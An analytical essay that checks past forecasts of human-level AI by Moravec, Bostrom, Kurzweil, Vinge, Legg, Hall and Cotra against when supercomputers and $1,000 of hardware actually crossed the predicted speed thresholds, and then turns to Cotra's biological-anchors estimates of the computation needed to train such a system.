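Hall put the disagreement about the brain's processing power on a logarithmic scale, which made it easier to follow. In his book *Beyond AI* (2007), he rated each machine by the exponent of its speed, so a computer running at 10¹¹ operations per second scored 11. He reprinted the passage in 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, short for "human equivalent processing power".

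Hall estimated the brain's computing power by adding powers of ten, with 11 for its neurons, 4 for the connections of each neuron and 2 for the firing rate, a total of 17. He reduced this to 16 because all three were maximum values and the brain doesn't always work at full capacity. He named this level after Kurzweil, who expected to have to simulate neurons. The next level, 13.5, is named after Moravec and averages the estimates in Moravec's books. Hall named the lowest level, 11, after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing computers were powerful enough. A top-end PC scored about 11 in 2007, so if Minsky was right, forecasters could no longer use hardware to predict when AI would arrive.

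Hall assumed that computers at a given price gained 2.5 points a decade. At that rate, a PC would take twenty years to get from 11 to 16, reaching Kurzweil's level in the late 2020s. Hall's own best guess at the requirement was Moravec's level, which he expected a $1,000 machine to reach around 2020.

By 2009, Hall had changed his mind about the hardware. He had not foreseen how quickly programmers would start using graphics chips for general computing. About $500 now bought two teraflops (2 × 10¹² FLOP/s), and he concluded that a Moravec-level machine was within a hobbyist's reach. Such a machine would have needed 16 cards costing about $8,000 in total, still eight times the price of the $1,000 machine.

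Those prices also affect Bostrom's forecast, which allowed a decade after the supercomputer crossing for researchers to gain access to comparable hardware. Fifty such cards cost $25,000 in total and had a combined peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Getting one program to use them all efficiently would have been difficult, but a laboratory could easily afford them. That access was therefore largely available by 2009, four years after the crossing.

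Hall said that, as far as raw speed was concerned, he would be happy to try to build an AI on one of these machines, but he gave no new date for AI. This may be because, as he described the field in 2007, decades of scarce computing had taught researchers to favour algorithms that ran quickly on one processor, and nobody yet had a working algorithm for general intelligence. On this view, AI would lag behind the hardware while researchers unlearned old habits, but he did not say for how long.

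### Kurzweil's nine-year gap

Kurzweil gave separate dates for the hardware and the AI from the start. His estimate of the brain used the same kind of multiplication as Bostrom's:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil used this figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he also predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Two years later, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he repeated the estimate and gave two dates for a $1,000 computer that would match it. One was "around the year 2023", from a formula fitted to a century of price data. The other was "around 2020", which he described as in line with his earlier predictions, along with supercomputers of the same power by 2010.

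Kurzweil's formula gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y as

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. The formula reaches the required 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023. In 2020 it gives only 1.1 × 10¹⁵, about an eighteenth of that, so the earlier date does not follow from the formula.

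The 2023 date also depends on what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly perform the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this factor of 100 brought the date forward by six years or slightly less. Without it, he would have predicted the $1,000 machine for about 2029, leaving no gap between the machine and human-level AI.

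In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used 10¹⁶, half his earlier figure. In an undated list of his predictions in Computerwoche, $1,000 buys that much computing in 2020, computers can simulate an entire human brain in 2025, and machine intelligence matches the human kind "in range and subtlety" in 2030. *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), in Scientific American, predicts the $1,000 computer by about 2020 and most of the software for intelligence by 2029.

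Kurzweil therefore allowed about nine years between the cheap machine and the AI. He called hardware this powerful "necessary but not sufficient", and thought the best way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design. In 2001 he also described another route, in which engineers would train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. This is much closer to how developers later built language models.

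A brain-equivalent computer without human-level AI in 2020 would not have proved Kurzweil wrong, because he had allowed until 2029 for the AI. This was a legitimate defence, since he had set the dates for both the hardware and the AI in advance, and the AI forecast still had a deadline. For supercomputers, the gap between the two dates was longer, from 2010 to 2029.

Kurzweil left unclear whether the second date depends on the first. By the figures Carlsmith used, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast. Closing that gap at Epoch AI's recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years would take until about 2037. If the AI needed nine years of work on cheap brain-scale computers, the second date should have moved to about 2046.

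Kurzweil kept his AI date of 2029 through a halved compute requirement, two hardware dates and a missed price target. He could reasonably say that a few expensive machines are enough to develop the software, but then the $1,000 computer was never the relevant threshold. His AI date probably depended less on the hardware calculation than his charts suggest.

Kurzweil changed what he predicted for 2029 more than he changed the date. In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, he again said that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, and acknowledged some controversy over the test's validity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both 2029 and his 2045 date for the singularity, when he expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to "do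 everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

Human-level intelligence, as Kurzweil described it in 2001, is a much harder target than the Turing test. He included musical talent, moving through the physical world and responding to emotion. A program could hold a convincing typed conversation without being able to move through the physical world at all, so the forecast could easily come true for the Turing test and fail for human-level intelligence.

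### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this on the steady growth of hardware and did not estimate the brain's computing power. He added a range to make the claim more definite: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines agreed with Moravec that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. That implies a date between 2002 and 2032, almost the same as Vinge's own range. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the hardware of the time could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

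Vinge expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, so a computer that only equalled the brain would not have tested his forecast. He said one sign that the singularity was not coming would be hardware growth levelling off in the early 2000s because chips had become too complex for people to design.

Ten years later, he thought the range was still reasonable but that he had missed the best objection to it. In notes from 2003, included in a reprint (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*), he considered the possibility that people would build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the most software can achieve grows with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware improved a thousandfold every decade, software would gain only the same fixed amount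 each decade. He suggested watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computers.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described this failure in more detail. Ambitious software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would stop paying for faster chips they couldn't use, and Moore's law would end without reaching any physical limit. Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in care homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

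In 2010, friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, he answered that it was (Vinge, 2010). Supercomputers had reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware seemed to be following Moravec's projection, and the levelling-off Vinge had described in 1993 had not happened. He kept his predicted range of 2005 to 2030. He died in 2024, six years before the end of that range.

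His revisions were more informative than repeating the dates would have been, because he added a reason he might be wrong and listed signs to look for before 2030. But he never said how much the absence of AI by 2010 should lower anyone's confidence, and he had given no probability for his range that he could have adjusted.

### Legg's distribution

Legg attached probabilities to his forecast, which he traced to Kurzweil's 1999 book. He read the book in about 2001, and for most of the following decade he predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025.

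In a London talk on 31 October 2009, Legg described how superintelligence might arrive in the early 2020s. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg assumed desktop computers would run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and researchers would understand both deep neural networks and how the brain learns from rewards. Groups would develop brain-like AI on the desktops, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. Superintelligence might suddenly appear when they moved their programs to the supercomputers. Legg's forecast thus involved both cheap and expensive machines, while most of the others were based on one or the other.

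Two months later, Legg (2009) predicted in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to human-level AI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, 2028 as the mean, and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% confidence range. The mean was later than his usual date because he had worked out his beliefs more systematically and found that he gave some weight to the 2030s.

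In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that anyone so confident in an 18-year window needed to explain why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. This is weak evidence for a 90% range, and Legg soon gave a wider one. When asked in 2011 for the year by which he was 90% confident that human-level AI would exist, he answered 2050.

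At the end of 2011, Legg nevertheless said his forecast was unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve with a long tail towards later dates) with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the distribution starts at the beginning of 2012, it implies a 90% chance of arrival by about 2036. His central date stayed the same, but his uncertainty about late arrival depended on how he expressed the forecast.

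In October 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He reasoned that computing power and data were both growing exponentially, which made algorithms that could use more of them increasingly valuable. He had expected that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on more data than a human experiences in a lifetime, and that this would start to make human-level AI possible. By 2023, he thought they had reached that point.

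This is a good account of how language models developed, but it differs from the argument he published in 2009. That argument relied on supercomputer speeds and what neuroscientists were learning about the brain, and did not mention the quantity of training data. He may have held the view all along and left it out, or he may have remembered most clearly the reasons that turned out to be right.

Legg's latest forecast has two targets. He sees a 50% chance by 2028 of an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later, between about 2031 and 2034. The "roughly human level" AI in his 2009 post could mean either, though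 it sounds more like the first.

In 2023, Legg said he expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and pointed out that he had only said 50%. When the interviewer asked what would most likely have caused a delay, he said he didn't know, because all the remaining problems looked solvable with some years of research. His 90% range from 2009, which runs until 2036, is a stricter test.

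## When was each threshold crossed, and by what measure?

Between 1997 and 2022, supercomputers passed all six of the speeds that matter most in these forecasts, from 10¹² to 10¹⁸ operations per second. $1,000 of hardware has passed the lowest three and is still far below the others. Forecasters usually predicted the supercomputer dates to within a few years, but their dates for $1,000 of hardware were much less reliable.

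The supercomputer dates below come from the TOP500 lists, which rank machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The $1,000 dates use a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price, so a $2,000 chip with a peak of 10¹³ counts as providing 5 × 10¹² for $1,000.

| Operations per second | First supercomputer and its measured speed | $1,000 of hardware and its peak speed |
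|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | June 1997: ASCI Red, 1.07 × 10¹² | By June 2008: Radeon HD 4850, 5 × 10¹² (32-bit) |
| 10¹³ | June 2002: Earth Simulator, 3.6 × 10¹³ | By May 2016: GeForce GTX 1080, 1.4 × 10¹³ (32-bit) |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005: Blue Gene/L, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ by the end of the year | By early 2024: Trainium2, 1.6 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | June 2013: Tianhe-2, 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | Not crossed; about 2039 at the recent rate |
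| 10¹⁷ | June 2018: Summit, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Not crossed; about 2043 |
| 10¹⁸ | June 2022: Frontier, 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | Not crossed; about 2049 |

The $1,000 dates are given as "by" a certain year because other hardware may have crossed earlier. AMD (2008) launched the Radeon HD 4850 as the first teraflop graphics card. It cost $199 according to Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon HD 4850 512MB Video Card Preview*, so $1,000 bought five of them, or about five teraflops. But ASBIS's *AMD Launches Industry's First Teraflop Consumer Graphics Card* reports that AMD already had a card with two chips on one board that passed 10¹². The 10¹³ date is less certain. At the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for graphics chips, one doubling from the five HD 4850s would reach 10¹³ in late 2010.

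The date when $1,000 first bought 10¹⁴ operations per second depends on the buyer. Epoch AI multiplies each AI chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, to compare chips built for different precisions. In early 2024, Amazon's Trainium2 chip gave about 2.6 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers for $1,000. But that price was Amazon's own cost, which outsiders could not get. Across all the AI chips sold at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or at most about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. On the recent trend, the average buyer would have crossed 10¹⁴ in the spring of 2026.

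The three remaining dates are extrapolations from the same average. Kurzweil's threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ is about 230 times what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025. That is 7.8 doublings, or 13 years at 1.7 years each. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives a crossing between 2037 and 2044.

Cheap hardware has also fallen further behind the largest machines. Hardware costing $1,000 reached 10¹² at most 11 years after supercomputers did, and 10¹⁴ at most 19 years after. If the recent trend continues, the gap for 2 × 10¹⁶ will be about 26 years. Supercomputers gained speed faster than chips became cheaper because their builders also bought more chips, so a forecaster can't get the $1,000 date by adding a fixed delay to the supercomputer date.

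### Did a 10-trillion-operation computer exist before 2008?

In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had "just about nailed" the forecast that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and that the actual year was 2008. But Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several supercomputers could already exceed that speed.

Moravec was right. The November 2003 list from TOP500 (2003) has three machines with measured speeds above 10¹³: the Earth Simulator in Japan at 3.59 × 10¹³, ASCI Q at Los Alamos at 1.39 × 10¹³, and a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers at Virginia Tech at 1.03 × 10¹³. The Earth Simulator had led the list since June 2002. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of IBM's Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁵ on Linpack, a hundred times faster than 10¹³.

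The Virginia Tech cluster is the best test of Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children*, which was for a $10 million machine before 2010. The cluster cost about $6 million, so the forecast came true at least six years before its deadline. Moravec was less precise than Yudkowsky's footnote suggests, but his error was being too cautious. The correction also means that anyone who expected human-level AI to follow soon after a machine with 10¹³ operations per second should have started to doubt it from 2002, not 2008.

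### Peak speed and precision

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real programs run more slowly, and on early supercomputers the difference could be large. IBM's ASCI White entered the TOP500 list in November 2000 with a measured speed of 4.9 × 10¹², according to R&D World. Its peak was 1.23 × 10¹³, a figure also given in the June 2003 list (TOP500, 2003). Using peak instead of measured speed therefore moves the 10¹³ crossing from June 2002 to November 2000. It also moves the 10¹⁷ crossing from 2018 to 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ but a measured speed of only 9.3 × 10¹⁶.

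The $1,000 column uses peak speeds throughout, which makes cheap hardware look better relative to the supercomputer column. It also understates the price of a working machine, because Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or the card it sits on, and leave out memory, the power supply and much else. Correcting for either problem would delay a crossing, but correcting for inflation would bring it forward. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the $1,000 in Moravec's forecast of that year would be about $2,000 today, which moves a crossing earlier by one doubling, or about two years.

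Numerical precision can matter more than either. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers because each operation needs less circuitry and less data. In 2008 AMD sold the FireStream 9250, a $999 processor built around the same chip as the HD 4850. It performed about 10¹² operations per second on 32-bit numbers but just over 2 × 10¹¹ on 64-bit numbers, according to Engadget. That fivefold difference equals 5.7 years of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for graphics chips.

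Speed at low precision is probably the fairer measure for comparing computers with brains. Bostrom assumed that each signal between neurons carries about 5 bits, and developers run neural networks successfully on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit numbers because simulations of physical systems often need them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit peak speeds and warns that training on modern chips may be faster than its chart shows, since developers typically train at lower precision.

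Moravec measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead of floating-point operations. In the peer commentary by Hanson and others, Sandberg objected that MIPS depends heavily on the test and the processor's design, and is probably good only for order-of-magnitude estimates. Moravec replied that he converted scores from standard test programs into MIPS, and that the tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. Grace's conversion puts Moravec's 1998 anchor of 10¹⁴ instructions per second at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The Earth Simulator passed that level in 2002, three years before Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

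A stricter reading of Moravec would exclude graphics cards, or at least discount them heavily. They reach peak speed only when thousands of calculations can run at once, whereas his test programs were ordinary ones running on ordinary processors. The fastest PC processor in 2010 reached about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the speed of a $199 graphics card from two years earlier. Graphics cards are the right hardware to count for today's AI, because neural networks run very well on them, but they are less obviously right for the hand-written robot programs Moravec expected.

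### One threshold, thirteen years apart

Accounting for memory speed can move a crossing date even further. Linpack performs many calculations on each number it fetches from memory, which keeps the processors busy. TOP500 also publishes results for the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), which solves equations in which most coefficients are zero. HPCG does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

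Consider the date on which a supercomputer first reached Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

- On Linpack, Tianhe-2 passed it in June 2013 at 3.4 × 10¹⁶.
- On HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine passed it in June 2026 at 2.2 × 10¹⁶. The previous leader, El Capitan, had reached only 1.74 × 10¹⁶.

Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer of this power by 2010. His date was off by three years on one test and sixteen on the other, though both used the same threshold and the same kind of machine.

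LineShine's speed on HPCG is only 0.8% of its peak. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a version of Linpack that allows lower precision. That is 360 times its HPCG result. LineShine is first on the main list but only fourth on the low-precision test, because it has no special hardware for such arithmetic, which is the kind AI developers use most.

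The better test depends on what the machine is meant to do. Training a large neural network consists mostly of multiplying dense tables of numbers, which resembles Linpack. A program imitating a single brain would have to look up the strength of a connection for almost every signal, which is closer to HPCG. Since most of the early forecasters were thinking of something like imitating a brain, the Linpack dates are probably too early for what they were predicting.

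Moravec had encountered this problem himself. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS.

The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. Bostrom observed in 1998 that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and concluded that enough processing speed would be harder to achieve than enough memory. AI chips have since broken this pattern. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each operation per second. Sandberg put the brain's memory at about 10¹⁴ bytes. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100, $1,000 buys about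 3 × 10⁹ bytes of this memory, roughly 1/30,000 of Sandberg's estimate. Developers can use cheaper, slower memory, but the processor then has to wait for data.

### Could an AI researcher use the machine?

Most of the computers that made the early crossings were not available for AI research. *World's first teraflop supercomputer decommissioned* (2006) reports that ASCI Red first passed 10¹² in the December before it entered the TOP500 list in June 1997. The machine belonged to a US government programme that TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* describes as focused on defence. Moravec recalled that nearly all the supercomputers of earlier decades had gone to nuclear weapons laboratories or National Security Agency code-breakers, and that even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper machines. He wrote that none of the computers that had passed 10¹³ by 2004 was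 available for robotics.

The Virginia Tech cluster shows that a university could afford such a machine by late 2003, about 17 months after the first one appeared on the list. Nobody gave it to AI researchers, but by then priorities were as much of an obstacle as price. A forecaster who wanted a machine any small research group could buy would have had to wait until graphics cards made 10¹³ affordable. In June 2008, ten HD 4850 cards cost about $2,000.

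### How good were the hardware forecasts?

The comparison below uses measured speeds for supercomputers and peak speeds for cheaper machines. It gives a range of dates where a machine's price makes it hard to tell exactly when a threshold was crossed.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Actual date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1976: 10¹² for $1 million | About 1986 | 1996–2003 | 10 to 17 years late |
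| Moravec 1978: 10¹² for $10 million | By about 2000 | 1996–2003 | At most about 3 years late |
| Moravec 1988: 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | By November 2003 | At least 6 years early |
| Moravec 1988: 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | By May 2016 | About 14 years early or more |
| Moravec 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | By early 2024 at Amazon's cost | About right |
| Bostrom 1998: supercomputer at 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 | Correct |
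| Bostrom 1998: supercomputer at 10¹⁷ | 2015 or 2024 | 2018 | Between the two dates |
| Kurzweil 2001: supercomputer at 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | 2013 | 3 years late |
| Kurzweil 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 or 2023 | Not crossed | Perhaps 16 to 19 years late |
| Hall 2007: about 3 × 10¹³ for $1,000 | Around 2020 | By early 2024 | Within a few years |
| Legg 2009: supercomputer at 10¹⁸ | By 2020 | 2022 | 2 years late |

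Moravec's 1974 idea of a machine costing billions by 1984 is left out because nobody spent the money. In 1976 he forecast that a $1 million computer would reach 10¹², but no computer at any price did so until ASCI Red, ten years after his date. He was wrong because he assumed that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years. His later forecasts used the historical rate and were accurate or too cautious.

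Bostrom's two supercomputer dates are the most impressive. From the end of 1997 to June 2018, top supercomputer speeds rose 80,000-fold, doubling every 15 months, midway between the two rates he had assumed. He was also right to doubt that the trend would last. From Summit in 2018 to LineShine in 2026, the fastest machine's speed doubled only about every 23 months, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten between June and November.

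Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was close, but his forecast for cheap computers was badly wrong. Epoch AI's doubling time for graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 is more than twice as long as the one in his formula. He had made the same kind of mistake around 1992, when he predicted in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* that a personal neural computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2012. He reasoned that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, making such machines a thousand times more powerful every seven and a half years. In 2016, four years after his date, a GTX 1080 gave less than a thousandth of that for $1,000.

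Kurzweil's later forecast still fails when simpler operations are counted. He expected simpler neural-network calculations to replace ordinary ones, and AI chips that work with short numbers have largely made that change. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, less than a hundredth of what he had predicted for 2023.

Moravec's $10 million machine and Bostrom's supercomputers arrived on time or early, so slow hardware can't explain why human-level AI did not follow. Kurzweil's $1,000 machine still does not exist, so nobody can yet test how soon human-level AI would follow it.

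## What happened when forecasters counted the computation needed to train a mind?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil asked how fast a computer must be to run a finished mind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI [transformative AI] with biological anchors*, asked how much computation a developer would need to train one. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a very large number of examples. By 2022 a training run had used more computation than Cotra's unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime of learning, without producing transformative AI. Cotra and the forecasters who built on her work still moved their dates earlier, largely because AI was improving faster than she had assumed.

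### Running a mind and training one

Cotra expected a transformative model to run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer passed twice that speed in 2013, so by the older method the hardware had existed for seven years when she wrote. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, because the developer has to run the model on every training example, and a large model may need trillions. Her estimates for training a network of this size start at about 10³¹ FLOP, which would take LineShine about 144,000 years.

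Moravec's factory computers would have done this learning, but he based his dates on the cheap machines that would run the copies and did not estimate how much computation the learning would take.

Cotra took her central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, from Carlsmith's study. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, so the total is between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Bostrom had assumed a similar number of synapses but 100 signals a second at each, at least fifty times Carlsmith's rate. Cotra then multiplied her figure for the brain by ten because she judged that the neural networks of 2020 were less efficient than brains.

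### Six answers to one question

Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain. The count could cover only a person's learning while growing up, or all of evolution as well. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that it best described the smallest sufficient training run.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
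| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
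| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The three horizon anchors use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model performs in a subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a human does in one second. D is the number of examples, which Cotra expected to grow with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model must process before a developer can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might get it only after months.

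For the short-horizon anchor, F is 10¹⁶ and the middle value of H is 32 seconds. Her network has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and would need about 22 trillion examples. Multiplying F, H and the number of examples gives 7 × 10³⁰, close to the median in the table.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Developers might need long horizons because evolution selected people for abilities that take years to bring benefits, such as learning a new skill. But a model that learns to predict what comes next may pick up most of the concepts it needs for longer tasks. She illustrated the difference with a mixture of tasks in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest ones, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. Raising the share from 20% to 80% cuts the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes,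 which reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of about 150,000.

She doubted the genome anchor because it implied that a developer could spend about $2.25 million to train a model, about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, to learn new video games quickly. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had succeeded.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm. She multiplied 10²¹ such animals by 10,000 FLOP/s each and by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Alexander's retrospective gives 10⁴⁵, which is 10,000 times too high.) She was 90% confident that this much computation or less would be enough. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, was far more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Its training had used about 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution used in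 one second by her estimate.

### From a requirement to 2052

Cotra's date is the year in which a project could afford the training run. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. She also assumes that, after 2025, spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output.

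The medium-horizon anchor puts the training run at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. AlphaStar cost about $1 million for 10²³ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. By 2045, ten halvings in price would make computation about a thousand times cheaper. Better algorithms would cut the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, the most that Cotra allowed for this anchor. The run would then cost about $300 billion. If the US economy grew 3% a year, one per cent of it would be about $440 billion by then, so the run would become affordable in about 2044.

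The anchors above this one make the overall median later. The full calculation gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

### What happened to the lifetime anchor?

The lifetime anchor is the one that developers have had a chance to test. It starts from a simple product:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP.

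Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, would make this 10²² to 10²⁶.

Cotra argued in advance that 10²⁴ was too low. Neural networks needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as about faces or how objects move, that a network has to learn. A comparison of human technologies with natural ones suggested that manufacturing a thing takes people 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources as it takes nature. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

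She also objected that AlphaStar's training had come within a factor of ten of the unadjusted figure for about $1 million, so if that little computation were enough, some company would probably have spent more and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸.

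| Version of the lifetime anchor | FLOP | Training run that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² | By 2019: AlphaStar, about 10²³ |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | By spring 2022: Google's language model PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | By early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, more than 10²⁶ |
| After the thousandfold increase | 10²⁷ | About autumn 2026, on trend |
| After the economic adjustment | 10²⁸ | About mid-2028, on trend |

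The figure for PaLM is from Epoch AI. The last two dates are extrapolated from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, on the assumption that the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent average. Individual models don't follow the trend closely. For example, GPT-5 took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

PaLM was not transformative, which is evidence against taking 10²⁴ at face value. But it had little bearing on Cotra's forecast, because she had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Even if she had abandoned the anchor entirely, she would have had only that 5% to reassign.

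Some forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from PaLM and gave the lifetime anchor more weight. Because PaLM could do new tasks after seeing only a few examples, they no longer thought neural networks' slow learning was a good reason to dismiss the anchor. Others replied that every version of Cotra's model allowed for rapid improvement at short tasks. Better evidence for a low compute requirement would be models that learned short tasks and could then do much longer ones with little extra training.

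Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. This favours the lower anchors, though the measurements do not show how much of the improvement came from training on long tasks rather than from skills learned on short ones.

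### Where the largest run of 2026 stands

On the same trend, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor is 10,000 times that amount, the medium-horizon anchor is 30 million times and the evolution anchor is 10¹⁴ times.

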